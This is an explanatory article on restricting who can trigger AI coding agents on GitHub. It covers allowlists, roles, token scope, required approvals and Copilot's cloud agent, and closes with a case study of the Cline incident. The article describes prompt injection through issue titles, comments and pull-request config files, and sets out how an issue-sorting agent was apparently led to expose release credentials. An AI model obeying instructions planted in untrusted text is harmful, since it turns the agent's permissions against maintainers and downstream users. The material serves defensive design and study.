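# Restricting who can trigger automatic AI processing: allowlists, privilege tiers and required review

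## What a trigger is, and where an AI agent can be restricted

An AI agent is a language model that can act through tools, for example by editing files, running commands or posting comments. A person can launch an agent by hand, but many organisations now set agents to start automatically when an event occurs, such as somebody filing a bug report or a monitoring alert firing. The trigger is the event that starts the agent, and the actor is the person or program whose action caused that event. Restricting automatic AI processing means setting rules for which actors may start the agent, what the agent may read and change, and who has to accept the result before it takes effect.

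The practice is easiest to observe in software development, because the platforms publish their rules and many projects develop their code publicly. Projects use AI agents to review proposed code, sort incoming reports, fix failing tests and maintain documentation, according to *GitInject* (2026), a study of attacks on such agents. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each provide a ready-made component for running their models this way on GitHub, which hosts the code of many software projects.

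### From an issue to a changed file

A GitHub repository holds a project's files and their revision history. Anyone can view a public repository and open an issue there. GitHub defines an issue as a suggested improvement, task or question, with its own discussion thread. For example, an outsider might open an issue to report that a program crashes on start-up.

If a human contributor took up the report, they would follow a standard process to submit a fix. A contributor without permission to change the repository makes a fork, a personal copy under their own account. A contributor with that permission can create a branch, a parallel version inside the same repository that leaves the main version unchanged. Either contributor then opens a pull request, a proposed change that the project's collaborators discuss and then either reject or accept by merging it into the main branch.

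An automatic run begins with a workflow, a file in the repository that names one or more triggering events and the jobs to run when they occur. According to GitHub's documentation page *Workflows*, GitHub responds to an event by searching the repository's workflow directory and starting a run for every file whose listed events match. The jobs run on a separate machine called the runner. One sample in GitHub's *Triggering a workflow* starts whenever someone opens an issue and attaches the label "triage" to it. The sample runs a fixed command that gives every issue the same label, so the person who opened the issue can't influence the result. An agent workflow can keep the same trigger but replace the fixed command with a language model. If the issue is a crash report, for example, the model reads it, decides which files matter, and may write a fix.

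The run needs an access token, which works like a password, to change anything on GitHub. GitHub creates a new token at the start of each job and limits it to the repository that contains the workflow. The token expires when the job finishes, which takes at most six hours on GitHub's own runners. Because the token belongs to the workflow, an outsider with permission to open an issue can start a run that may have permission to edit the project's files.

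One run can also start another. To limit this, GitHub does not start new workflows in response to actions that a workflow performs with its own token, apart from two kinds of event that exist for that purpose. A project that wants one workflow to start others can use somebody's personal access token instead, and then the "triage" label from the first workflow starts every workflow that waits for a label. A rule that checks only the latest actor will then check the trusted account that caused the second event and miss the outsider who caused the first.

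### Five roles

Most trigger restrictions use the roles a project has already given its members. GitHub's *Repository roles for organizations* lists five, from lowest to highest: read (for people who view and discuss), triage, write, maintain and admin. These roles differ in the rights that affect automatic runs.

| Action | Read | Triage | Write | Maintain | Admin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open an issue | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
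| Send a pull request from a fork | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Apply a label | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Edit or run a workflow | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Give an approval that counts as a required review | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Merge a pull request | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Push to a protected branch | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Merge into a protected branch without an approving review | no | no | no | no | yes |

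Write access is a convenient test of who is trusted because the platform already records it, but it also grants other powers. People with write access can edit the workflow files, including the rule that sets who may start the agent. GitHub warns in its security guidance that they can also read every secret configured in the repository. As a partial remedy, it suggests naming an owner for the workflow directory, so that a designated reviewer must approve any proposed change to it.

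Small mistakes about what each role can do can let more people trigger a workflow than a project intended. The *GitHub Actions Security Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, recommends that projects consider starting sensitive workflows by label, and gives as its reason that only accounts with write permission can apply one. But according to GitHub's own table, the triage role can apply labels too. A project that followed the advice would therefore let in people it never meant to trust with code. And if a workflow with a personal access token labels every new issue, as in GitHub's sample, an outsider can set off a label trigger just by opening an issue.

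### Prompt injection

The agent receives both the crash report and the project maintainers' instructions as text. In a prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by placing instructions in content the agent will process, and the agent follows them as though they came from the maintainers.

Older automation has a related weakness called script injection, in which a carelessly built workflow pastes an outsider's text into a command and the machine runs part of that text as code. GitHub's remedy is to store the text in a variable, which the shell treats as plain data, so the injected code never runs. This remedy doesn't protect an agent, because the agent's whole task is to understand the text. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026) makes the same distinction, explaining that the attack on an agent works through meaning and the text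 need not be valid code in any language. A filter that looks for suspicious commands would therefore miss an attack phrased as a polite request.

According to the same study, the text can arrive through the prompt itself, files that feed the prompt, command-line arguments, environment variables and files in the agent's working folder. *GitInject* gives an example of the last route, in which a pull request adds a configuration file and the agent loads it as context with higher priority than ordinary content. A project that screens the text of its issues but lets the agent load any file from a pull request still leaves this route unscreened.

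The potential harm depends on what else the agent has. *GitInject* uses the programmer Simon Willison's phrase "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. Agents in workflows easily acquire all three, because they inherit the workflow's token, read what strangers write, and post comments that every contributor can see. OWASP considers a workflow at risk if untrusted users can start it and it has access to secrets or to a token with write access. Its real-world example is the Cline incident, in which anyone could start an agent that sorted issues.

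### The confused deputy

A program can use its own permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them, a problem much older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells what Hardy called a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, which turned source code into runnable programs, kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the staff gave it permission to write files there. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user entered the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user did not have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records with debugging output.

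Hardy concluded that the compiler "serves two masters". It drew some authority from the user who ran it and some from its licence, and it could not specify which it was using when it opened a file. He found the obvious fixes inadequate. Refusing to write outside the user's own directory would have blocked users who had good reasons to want output elsewhere. Refusing to write to the billing file by name would not have protected the other sensitive files in that directory, or those added later. The rules for opening a file grew until Hardy needed fourteen logical operators to write them down.

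He preferred a different design, in which programs use capabilities. A capability is a single object that identifies a file and carries the right to write to it. A user who wanted debugging output in the billing file would have had to supply a capability for that file, which the user did not have.

An agent started by an outsider's issue is in the same position as the compiler in Hardy's example. It acts on the outsider's text using the workflow's token. Hardy notes that the code for the debugging output was correct when the programmers wrote it and became wrong later, when someone added the licence. Similarly, an agent that sorts issues may be harmless for months, until a maintainer gives its workflow a token with write access. Nobody reviewing the agent's instructions would notice, because the instructions have not changed.

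The comparison also understates the difficulty, because an agent receives free text and chooses its own operations, whereas Hardy's compiler received a file name and did one predictable thing with it.

### Authority, permission and approval

Designers have to distinguish authority, permission and approval, which can all be called "permission" in everyday speech. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) defines authority as the full range of resources that a person or program may reach and effects it may produce. A permission is one specific entry in that range, such as the right to add a label. An approval is an explicit confirmation, by the user or a designated reviewer, that lets a sensitive operation go ahead or expands what the agent may do. In the example, the outsider has permission to open an issue, the workflow's token carries authority over parts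 of the repository, and a maintainer who accepts the agent's pull request gives an approval.

Permission at one boundary does not imply permission at the next. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a document that an agent may read but may not send to anyone. They also point out that information can properly influence an agent without carrying any authority. If the crash report shows that the program fails on start-up, the agent should use that fact, but a request in the same report for the project's passwords has no authority. Prompt injection succeeds when a system fails to maintain this distinction.

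Approval is an old idea in computer security theory. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), define a "prescript" as a rule that someone must follow before gaining access, intended to allow human judgment about whether the access is needed. They could assume that what was approved would not change afterwards, but a designer of agent workflows cannot. OWASP describes this problem in workflows that start on a comment: a maintainer reviews a pull request and comments to approve a test run, but the contributor changes the pull request before the run begins. OWASP recommends that the comment name the exact version of the code the maintainer reviewed. Zhou and Zhang describe SUDP, a research system that applies this idea to agents more generally and comes close to what Hardy wanted. The user approves a standardised description of one operation, and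 a custodian holding the credentials executes only that operation.

### Four places for a control

A designer can intervene at four points between the outsider and the changed file.

The earliest point at which an agent can be restricted is the trigger. A trigger restriction is a rule about which actors may start the agent. It is usually an allowlist, which names the permitted actors and refuses everyone else. A list of excluded actors is weaker because it admits every account that nobody thought to exclude. For example, one of GitHub's sample workflows comments on a pull request unless the author is one of two named bots, which is sensible for housekeeping but would make a poor security rule. Saltzer and Schroeder argued for basing access on permission and refusing by default. A mistake in an allowlist usually locks out someone who should be in and who then complains, while a mistake in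 an exclusion list lets someone in and may leave no sign. By the same reasoning, a wildcard entry (usually an asterisk) defeats an allowlist because it admits everyone, even though the list still appears to restrict access.

Each run of an AI agent costs money, and OWASP warns of "denial-of-wallet" attacks, in which an outsider repeatedly starts a paid model to run up the bill. Trigger restrictions can block these runs before they start, whereas later controls, such as reviewing the agent's output, apply only after the money is spent.

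GitHub has a setting that requires a maintainer to approve workflow runs only for first-time contributors. OWASP advises against it because an attacker can get a spelling fix accepted and then submit a malicious change, which would run without approval. It recommends requiring approval for all external contributors, although this gives maintainers more runs to approve.

The second point of restriction is what the agent reads, which is often confused with who starts it. If a maintainer with full write access tells the agent to look into an outsider's crash report, the trigger restriction has worked as designed, but the agent is now reading an outsider's text. A limit on reading would withhold some of that text. One such limit is an author filter, which admits or removes text according to who wrote it. Limits like this can also withhold outsiders' bug reports, which are often the reason for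 having the agent.

The third point is what the agent can change. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege holds that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of rights that the job requires. They argued that fewer rights limit the damage from an accident or error and leave fewer programs to examine when someone asks how a right was misused. GitHub applies the principle to the workflow's token, which it recommends setting to read-only by default, with rights added for individual jobs as needed. OWASP also advises projects to enable only the agent tools that the task requires. A separate branch limits the agent further, because it can write freely there without touching the version that people use.

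Least privilege is harder to apply to an agent than to a fixed command, whose required rights someone can work out in advance. Zhou and Zhang observe that an agent chooses its steps as it runs, and that two ways of reaching the same goal may need different resources. Whoever sets the token's rights must therefore either guess narrowly, which makes some runs fail, or guess generously, which grants rights that a run may not need.

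The last point is required approval, which means that a specified kind of person must accept an action or change before it takes effect. On GitHub, a project can require at least one approving review before anyone merges into a protected branch. It can also require approval earlier, by withholding certain secrets from a job until a reviewer agrees.

An approval is most useful when it comes from someone other than the person who requested the work. This is called separation of duties. In accounting, for example, the clerk who enters a payment does not also release it. Saltzer and Schroeder described a technical counterpart, a lock that needs two keys held by different people, so that no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open it. Their examples were bank safe-deposit boxes and the firing of nuclear weapons. A two-person rule applies the same principle to actions, so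 that nobody can both start and authorise the same one. Agents make this rule easy to break without noticing. If workflows can approve pull requests, one workflow can provide the second approval for a change that another wrote. GitHub therefore offers a setting that stops workflows from creating or approving pull requests. Only users with write access can start GitHub Copilot's cloud agent, which works on a separate branch and needs a second approver.

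### Reduced and shifted risk

Controls at different points affect one another, because people adjust to them. The following example is invented, and its numbers are round figures chosen for easy arithmetic. It concerns a single hostile issue, written by an outsider to mislead an agent. Before the issue does harm, the text has to reach the agent, the text has to mislead the agent, and every later check has to miss the result. Each probability assumes that the step before it has happened, so the risk is their product:

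risk = P(text reaches agent) × P(text misleads agent) × P(no later check stops the result)

In a hypothetical project with an open trigger, every such issue reaches the agent. One in ten misleads it, and reviewers miss one in five of the bad results. The project then lets only maintainers start the agent, and they do so on 30% of outsiders' posts. Some months later, the reviewers have noticed that a maintainer starts every run, so they check less carefully and miss half of the bad results.

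| Situation | Reaches agent | Misleads agent | Passes later checks | Risk | Per 1,000 hostile issues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone can start the agent | 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.020 | 20 |
| Only maintainers can start it | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.006 | 6 |
| The same, after reviewers relax | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.015 | 15 |

Before anyone adjusted to it, the restriction prevented 14 successful attacks per thousand attempts. Reviewers then missed more bad results, which allowed nine of those attacks to succeed again and reduced the lasting gain to five. A control reduces risk to the extent that the product stays lower after everyone has adjusted, and shifts risk to the extent that the danger moves to another person, text or step. The restriction in the example did both, since some of the danger moved from the trigger to the review. If the reviewers had come to miss two thirds of the bad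 results, the risk would have returned to its original level (0.30 × 0.10 × 0.67 is about 0.020), and the allowlist would only have added work for the project's maintainers.

The 30% figure holds only if maintainers choose hostile posts as often as harmless ones. Experienced maintainers might pass over a strange report, so fewer hostile posts would reach the agent. But an attacker who knows that a maintainer must pick the issue has good reason to write one that looks detailed and helpful, and such an issue might reach the agent far more than 30% of the time.

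The product also doesn't measure how much harm each success does, which is what least privilege mostly reduces. If the agent's token only allows it to post comments, the same 20 successes per thousand do much less harm than they would with a token that lets it rewrite the project's code. Some danger remains, because another agent or a hurried maintainer may act on what a comment says.

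## GitHub Copilot's cloud agent: write access, a separate branch and a second approver

GitHub sells an AI agent called Copilot cloud agent, which it launched in 2025 as Copilot coding agent. A developer assigns an issue to Copilot as they would to a colleague. The agent starts a virtual machine, copies the repository onto it, works on the task and pushes its changes to a draft pull request. When it finishes, it asks the developer for a review. At launch, GitHub promised that adding Copilot to a team would not weaken the team's security, and it turned on several controls by default. These include a restriction on who can trigger the agent, a separate branch for its changes and a rule about who may approve them.

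Almost everything public about these controls comes from GitHub's own documentation and announcements. These describe how GitHub intends the controls to work, but give no figures on how many attacks or mistakes the controls prevent.

### Starting the agent

According to GitHub, only users with write access to a repository can start the agent there. In the crash report example, an outsider can open the issue, but Copilot does nothing until someone with write access assigns the issue to it. GitHub also never shows the agent comments from users without write access, so those users can't use comments to start the agent or to give it text to read.

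For the first few months after launch, the agent responded automatically to review comments on its pull request. Since August 2025 it has responded only when someone with write access mentions @copilot in the comment. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent* (2025) mostly cites convenience as the reason. Developers wanted to leave notes on a pull request without the agent treating them as commands, and to keep the final say when other people commented. The change probably also helps security, because the agent now treats fewer comments as instructions.

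An outsider's text can still reach Copilot when an authorised user assigns the outsider's issue to it. GitHub first removes hidden characters and HTML comments. A maintainer viewing the issue in a browser would not see HTML comments, so this filter brings the text the agent receives closer to what the maintainer could see.

The restriction's effect depends on how many people have write access. A small open-source project may give it to only three maintainers, but if a company gives it to every engineer, the rule excludes almost no one except outsiders.

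### The branch

For a new task, GitHub creates a branch whose name begins with "copilot/", and the agent can push only to that branch. The agent can't run Git commands directly, and the repository's branch protections apply to it. It also can't mark its draft pull request as ready for review, approve a pull request or merge one.

GitHub has loosened the branch limit since the launch, when the agent could push only to branches it had created. In October 2025, it began letting developers request changes to any existing pull request by mentioning @copilot (GitHub, 2025). The agent put those changes in a second pull request on top of the first, so the original didn't change until the developer merged the second. By May 2026, the agent pushed commits directly to the existing pull request's branch by default, and developers who wanted a separate pull request had to ask for one in their comment.

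The main version of the code is equally safe under both arrangements, because the original pull request still has to pass its own review. But the developer loses the chance to refuse the agent's work before it mixes with theirs, so the later reviewer has to examine both together.

### Approval before workflows run

In many projects, a push to a pull request starts workflows that test the new code. These workflows run the code on a machine that may hold secrets and a token with permissions on the repository. The agent may also have changed a workflow file, which would change what the machine does.

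By default, GitHub runs no workflows on Copilot's changes until a user with write access clicks "Approve and run workflows". In *Review output from Copilot*, GitHub asks that user to inspect the changes first, especially any in the workflow directory. The person who requested the work can give this approval alone. The launch post told developers that workflows would not run "without your approval", while the current rule requires only that the approver have write access. GitHub involves a second person later, at the merge.

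On 13 March 2026 GitHub gave repository administrators a setting that skips this approval. GitHub explains in *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* that it treats Copilot like an outside contributor to an open-source project, and that waiting for a human delays the test results. The delay matters more for an agent than for most contributors, since the agent can revise its work within minutes if someone tells it that a test failed. Approval is still required by default, and only administrators can change that.

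Beside the setting, GitHub warns that unreviewed code written by Copilot may gain write access to the repository or reach its secrets. Required review of the pull request does not remove that risk, because the code can run before anyone reviews it. If the code copies a secret during a test run, rejecting the pull request later doesn't undo the copying.

The risk of skipping the approval therefore depends on what the workflows can access. If a project's tests run with a read-only token and no secrets, skipping it adds little risk and gives faster results. The risk is much greater if the workflows can also publish releases. GitHub describes the setting as covering the whole repository, so a project with both kinds of workflow can't skip approval for only the low-risk ones.

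Some automatic checks remain in either case. Before it completes a pull request, the agent runs CodeQL, a program that searches code for security flaws, and scans for passwords and keys left in the text. It also compares newly added dependencies (outside code that the project loads) with a database of known malware and serious vulnerabilities. Copilot code review, a separate feature that comments on pull requests, reviews the changes as well. The agent then tries to fix any problems these checks find. Administrators can also switch the checks off, and GitHub mentions speed as one reason to do so.

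### The second approver

GitHub doesn't let people approve their own pull requests. If a project requires one approval, every change written by a person therefore needs two people, the author and an approver. When an agent writes the change, the agent is the author, so the person who asked for it could approve it without breaking the rule or involving anyone else.

Suppose a developer, Ana, works on a billing program that requires one approval for each change. She asks Copilot to change how the program rounds totals, and Copilot opens a pull request. Ana did not write the code, so the ordinary rule would let her approve the pull request and then merge it. The record would list an author and an approver, but Ana would be the only person who had made any decision about the change.

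Ana could do damage this way even if she is honest. If she has misunderstood how the law requires totals to be rounded, she will put the mistake into her request and then miss it in the result. Someone who stole her account could use the same route to do damage on purpose. For GitLab, another code-hosting service, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has a similar rule that tells projects to stop people from approving their own changes, citing separation of duties.

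GitHub does not count the requester's approval of Copilot's pull request, so someone else has to approve it before anyone can merge it. A version of this rule has existed since the launch, and GitHub says it is meant to keep existing review requirements working as their owners expect.

The table shows the minimum number of people needed to merge a change into the main branch. It excludes cases where administrators use their right to merge without an approving review.

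| Approvals the repository requires | Change written by a person | Copilot's change, if the requester's approval counted | Copilot's change under GitHub's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

Without the rule, every project that requires approvals would have one fewer independent reviewer whenever somebody used the agent. Projects that require only one approval would have no independent review at all.

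The rule has no effect in the first row, where no approvals are required and it therefore does not matter whether Ana's counts. GitHub states the rule only for repositories that require pull request approvals and does not say what happens in others. Anyone with write access can merge a pull request in a repository without required approvals, so Ana could presumably ask for the change, look it over and merge it alone. Copilot still could not merge the change itself, so a human would have to do it. GitHub says a human must review the agent's drafts, but here that review would depend on Ana actually reading the code, since GitHub would not require anyone's approval.

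So GitHub's rule preserves a project's existing two-person rule but does not create one. This is reasonable for a programmer working alone, who has nobody else to ask. A team that assumes Copilot comes with a second approver needs to check that its main branch requires at least one approval, and which administrators can bypass that requirement. Even then, a second approver helps only to the extent that they read the change carefully.

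To apply the rule, GitHub has to identify who asked for the work. It lists Copilot as the author of each commit and the requester as co-author, signs the commit, and adds a link to the log of the agent's session. These records also help people trace how a bad change got in.

GitHub's descriptions don't make clear whether a reviewer's approval counts if that reviewer asked Copilot to add commits to someone else's pull request. The rule refers to the user who asked Copilot to create the pull request, but Copilot can now also push to pull requests that people opened. For example, Ana's colleague Ben could review a pull request she wrote, ask Copilot to add a few commits, and then approve the whole thing. Two people would have taken part, but perhaps only Ben would have looked at the commits he requested.

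### Approval by Copilot

GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) describes a September 2026 feature that could bring the number of people involved back down. Administrators can let Copilot code review submit approvals that count towards the required number. The feature is off by default, and GitHub's October documentation still describes it as a public preview. Repository administrators can choose which file paths Copilot may approve. New commits cancel its approval, as they do a human reviewer's.

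Five days before that announcement, GitHub (2026) had extended full code reviews to pull requests opened by the cloud agent. Neither announcement says whether Copilot's approval can count toward the required approvals when Copilot also wrote the pull request. If it can, Ana could ask the cloud agent for a change, get the approval from Copilot code review and merge the result. The last column's figure for one required approval would then fall from two people to one. Even if GitHub excludes that case, Ana could write the rounding change herself and Copilot could supply the only approval, so again only one person would be involved.

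Some teams will let Copilot's review count as an approval for low-risk files, and the path setting lets them limit this to documentation, for example. They have good reasons to exclude sensitive code. GitHub advises users to supplement Copilot's feedback with a human review, and Copilot code review skips certain files, including those that manage dependencies. It also takes its custom instructions from the branch under review, so that developers can test changes to them before merging. A pull request can therefore alter the instructions for its own review, which matters much more when that review can count as an approval.

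### Automations

In all of these cases a person starts each task. With automations, which GitHub introduced on 2 June 2026, a user writes a prompt and chooses a trigger once, and the cloud agent then runs whenever the trigger fires. The first triggers were an hourly, daily or weekly timer, a new issue, and a new or updated pull request (GitHub, *Schedule and automate tasks with Copilot cloud agent*, 2026). On 3 August GitHub added a trigger for comments that contain a phrase the user has chosen (GitHub, 2026).

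By default, automations ignore events caused by users without write access. According to GitHub's *About Copilot automations*, this is meant to reduce the risk of prompt injection, for instance when an external contributor opens an issue. An outsider's crash report would therefore not trigger an automation that runs on new issues. A team that wants the agent to sort outsiders' reports has to change the setting, which removes this protection.

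Automations work only in private and internal repositories, where strangers can't open issues, so the default has not yet been tested in the hardest case. GitHub said in June that support for public repositories was coming soon, but its September documentation still excludes them. For now, the default mostly restricts people who already have the organisation's permission to read the code.

Any user with write access can create an automation, and GitHub's description of the opt-in addresses the user without reserving the choice for administrators. Administrators can disable automations for a repository, but they can't see the ones that other people have created. GitHub stores automations outside the repository's files, so they have no version history there and don't go through pull requests.

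Unlike changes to ordinary workflows, automations can escape required review. An organisation can require a designated reviewer for every change to its workflow directory, but one of its developers could still create an automation that accepts events from people without write access, and nobody would have to review it. Others with access to the repository can see each session's prompt, logs and results, but only after the automation has run.

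GitHub acknowledges that untrusted text may become part of an automation's prompt, and it lets users limit the consequences by choosing which tools the automation can use. An automation that sorts issues needs a tool for changing labels but not one for pushing code. If it has only the label tool, a successful prompt injection could apply the wrong labels, which might still start another workflow that is triggered by a label. Users can pick the tools themselves or ask Copilot to suggest them based on the prompt. GitHub bills each run to the automation's creator, who therefore has a personal reason to limit what triggers it.

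For approvals, GitHub treats the automation's creator as the requester. If Ana created the automation, GitHub attributes its pull requests to her and she can't approve them. As described, the rule doesn't include the person who triggers the automation. Ben, who also has write access, might open an issue that starts Ana's automation and then approve the resulting pull request. The record would name two people, but Ana might not have known about the run, and Ben would have both supplied the text that shaped the change and approved the result. A stricter rule would bar both the creator and the person who triggered the run from approving the pull request.

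GitHub notes that one automation can set off another, for example by opening an issue. It relies on the approval of workflow runs to keep workflows from joining such a chain, but that approval does not stop the second automation from starting. A repository that uses the March setting to skip the approval appears to lose this safeguard too, although its administrator may have changed the setting months before anyone created an automation.

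### Actor rules and event rules

Only users with write access can start the agent, release its code for testing or create automations. By default, running workflows in general also requires write access. On 18 June 2026 GitHub announced workflow execution protections, which let an organisation separate the right to contribute code from the right to run workflows.

Trigger rules kept in workflow files are weak because people with write access can edit them. GitHub used to decide whether to run a workflow by reading the file in the commit that triggered it, so an attacker's edited version would run. With the new protections, administrators can set an allowlist outside the file for a repository, an organisation or a whole enterprise, and GitHub checks it before any run begins.

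Actor rules set who can trigger workflows. They can name individual users, repository roles, outside applications, Copilot, or Dependabot, which is GitHub's tool for updating dependencies. Event rules set which events can start a run. For example, an organisation might give a contractor write access but adopt an actor rule that admits only the maintain and admin roles. The contractor could push code to a branch, but the push would start no workflow, even if the contractor had edited the workflow file to remove every check. Someone with an admitted role would have to run the tests, so the added safety takes some of the maintainers' time.

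With an event rule, an organisation could forbid the event "pull_request_target" in all its repositories. This event starts a workflow in response to a pull request but gives it the rights of the repository that receives the request. GitHub's *Workflow execution protections* says attackers exploit it most often in public repositories. The ban would apply even if a team had written a careless workflow file. Organisations can similarly restrict manual starts to maintainers.

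Actor rules can name Copilot, so an organisation might use one to block workflow runs that Copilot triggers, including in repositories whose administrators have switched off the approval step. GitHub does not explain how the two settings combine. The cloud agent's own working environment also runs on GitHub Actions, so a broad rule might block more than its author intended. GitHub's "evaluate mode" shows what a rule would block without blocking it.

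An actor rule still has the limits of any check on identity, and can't tell a maintainer from a thief using the maintainer's account.

GitHub released the protections as a public preview, and they were still in preview as of August 2026, according to TechRepublic's *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them*. Until an administrator writes the rules, every user with write access can trigger workflows, as before June.

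## The Cline incident: an issue-sorting agent that anyone could start

Claude Code Action runs Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, in a project's workflows. Unlike Copilot's automations, it also works in public repositories, where outsiders can open issues. By default, only people with write access can start it, as with Copilot, but a project can turn that rule off. Cline, a company that makes an open-source coding tool, turned it off in December 2025 so that Claude could sort its incoming issues. In February 2026, someone used one of Cline's release credentials to publish an unauthorised version of its software.

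### Who can start Claude Code Action

A project can set the action to run when someone writes "@claude" in an issue or comment, or give it a standing prompt that runs on every matching event. According to Anthropic, the action checks the account that triggered it before Claude starts in both cases. On issues and pull requests, the account must have write access. It must also belong to a human, unless the project has listed the bot as an exception, because bots could otherwise trigger Claude in a loop. If either check fails, the run fails. Runs on a timer skip the write-access check because no user triggers them.

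According to *Security*, a page in Anthropic's documentation for the action, a listed bot doesn't need write access. Anyone can create a GitHub App, a program with its own identity on GitHub. If a public project uses a wildcard to admit all bots, an outsider may be able to start the agent through their own app.

The setting for people, "allowed_non_write_users", accepts a list of usernames or a wildcard. Anthropic labels the setting "RISKY" and warns that it bypasses the action's primary security mechanism. It tells projects to use the setting only in workflows with extremely limited permissions, such as an issue-labeling workflow whose token can edit only issues. Anthropic had published a warning in these terms by 20 November 2025, a month before Cline added its workflow.

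Projects have a good reason to use the setting, because most bug reports come from outsiders. Under the default rule, Claude would sort only the issues opened by people with write access, who can already label their own. A list of usernames can cover regular contributors, but a project can't know in advance who will find the next bug. To have every report sorted, it must either let anyone start the agent or ask a maintainer to start each run, which brings back some of the work the agent was meant to remove. According to Tenki, a company that sells an AI code reviewer, Anthropic's own sample workflow for sorting issues used the wildcard, and other projects copied it.

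### From the sorting workflow to the release credentials

Cline added its workflow on 21 December 2025. In the company's own account, *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), the workflow combined the wildcard with command-line access. *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026), by the security researcher who found the flaw, lists eight tools that Claude could use, including ones for editing files and fetching web pages. According to Anthropic's current documentation for the action, Claude has no command-line access in this kind of workflow until the project grants it.

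Cline had limited the workflow in other ways. Its token could read the repository and edit issues but could not push code. Willison (2026) points out that the workflow had no access to the credentials for publishing releases. But the workflow shared temporary build storage with the one that published Cline's nightly releases, and an attacker who controlled the agent could use that storage to reach the release credentials.

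Cline's credentials for nightly releases, which are automatic test versions, were as powerful as those for ordinary releases. Cline distributes its command-line program through npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. Khan explains that npm ties a publishing token to a package, and that Cline used one package for both kinds of release. Cline later told him that its production releases required a maintainer's approval, but someone with the nightly token could bypass that requirement by publishing to npm directly.

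| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 December 2025 | Cline adds the issue-sorting workflow |
| 1 January 2026 | Khan reports the flaw to Cline privately |
| 28 January | An outsider opens an issue that a later investigation identifies as the attack |
| 31 January to 3 February | Several of Cline's nightly release runs fail in an unusual way |
| 9 February | Khan publishes his findings, and Cline removes the workflow |
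| 11 February | Cline tells Khan that it has replaced all its publishing credentials |
| 17 February | Someone publishes an unauthorised release with a token that still works |

Khan sent his first report through GitHub's private channel and by email. He tried again on 8 January, 18 January and 7 February, and got nothing back except a ticket number. After 39 days he published his findings, and Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes.

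Cline then began to replace its credentials but deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. According to Rizwan, the team checked its work on an npm management page, which showed no active tokens because it didn't list the exposed one. On 10 February Khan received an anonymous email from someone who claimed to have working Cline credentials, and he forwarded the information to Cline. The company replied the next day that it had revoked every old token and that users did not need to do anything. It also said that an audit had found no unauthorised releases, but one appeared six days later.

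### Differences between the accounts

The accounts agree that the release went out at 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February. According to Rizwan, Cline published a clean version at 11:23 a.m., which makes the exposure 7 hours and 57 minutes. Cline's letter to Khan adds that it marked the bad version as deprecated at 11:30, which would make the exposure 8 hours and 4 minutes, so it lasted about eight hours by either measure.

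The figure of roughly 4,000 downloads comes from *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026), published by the security company StepSecurity. It is plausible, since a report collected in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* puts Cline's usual traffic at around 90,000 npm downloads a week, an average of about 4,300 every eight hours. But the number of downloads doesn't equal the number of people who installed the package, because build machines also install packages and one person may install a package several times.

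The date of the break-in is harder to establish. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) says an unknown actor exploited the flaw eight days after Khan's disclosure. That date can be right only for the release, on 17 February. Cline had deleted the sorting workflow on 9 February, so nobody could have attacked it eight days later, and whoever published the release must have had a token obtained earlier.

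*Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026) dates the break-in to before the disclosure. Bargury investigated with an AI tool and recovered a deleted issue from a public archive of GitHub activity. An unknown account had opened the issue on 28 January UTC (the evening of 27 January in the United States), and its title closely resembled text Khan had used in his tests. Khan says the account was not his and that he tested only on a copy of Cline's repository. That copy was public, and Bargury concludes that the attacker probably found the flaw by watching Khan's activity there.

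The archive is good evidence that someone tried the attack on 28 January. The failed nightly runs a few days later are consistent with a successful attempt, although Khan says only that the sorting workflow was the most obvious way in. Cline has confirmed that its token was exposed and that a third party used it, but Rizwan does not explain how that person obtained it. No one has publicly shown that the person who opened the issue also published the release. Bargury is highly confident in his attribution. He thinks the attacker was a bug hunter giving a demonstration, partly because the same account had tested a repository that another company had set up for bug hunters. That would explain the mild payload, but the motive is still a guess. The Hacker News reported that the attacker's identity and aims were unclear.

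### Which control would have broken the chain

The Cline incident shows that an outsider's issue can endanger a project's releases even when the agent can't push code. How often this happens is unknown, because nobody has counted the hostile issues that such agents handled without harm. Khan reports that Claude followed his planted instructions in every attempt, but he used one model on a copy of the repository. Finding out how many projects leave the trigger open would require a survey. The incident is still useful for testing controls, since each step of the attack is known well enough to ask what would have happened if Cline had blocked it.

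Anthropic's default allowlist would have stopped the attack before Claude read the issue, because the outsider's account did not have write access. It would also have blocked nearly all of Cline's users, leaving the agent few issues to sort.

Cline could instead have left it to maintainers to start Claude on outsiders' issues. Anthropic recommends reviewing the raw text of outside contributions before Claude processes them, and a maintainer doing this might have noticed that the title gave instructions to an AI. In Bargury's timeline, the attacker closed the issue and changed its title after about five minutes, so a maintainer would probably never have started Claude on it. But an attacker who expected a maintainer's review would have left the issue open and disguised the instructions better, so the result would have depended on how carefully maintainers read.

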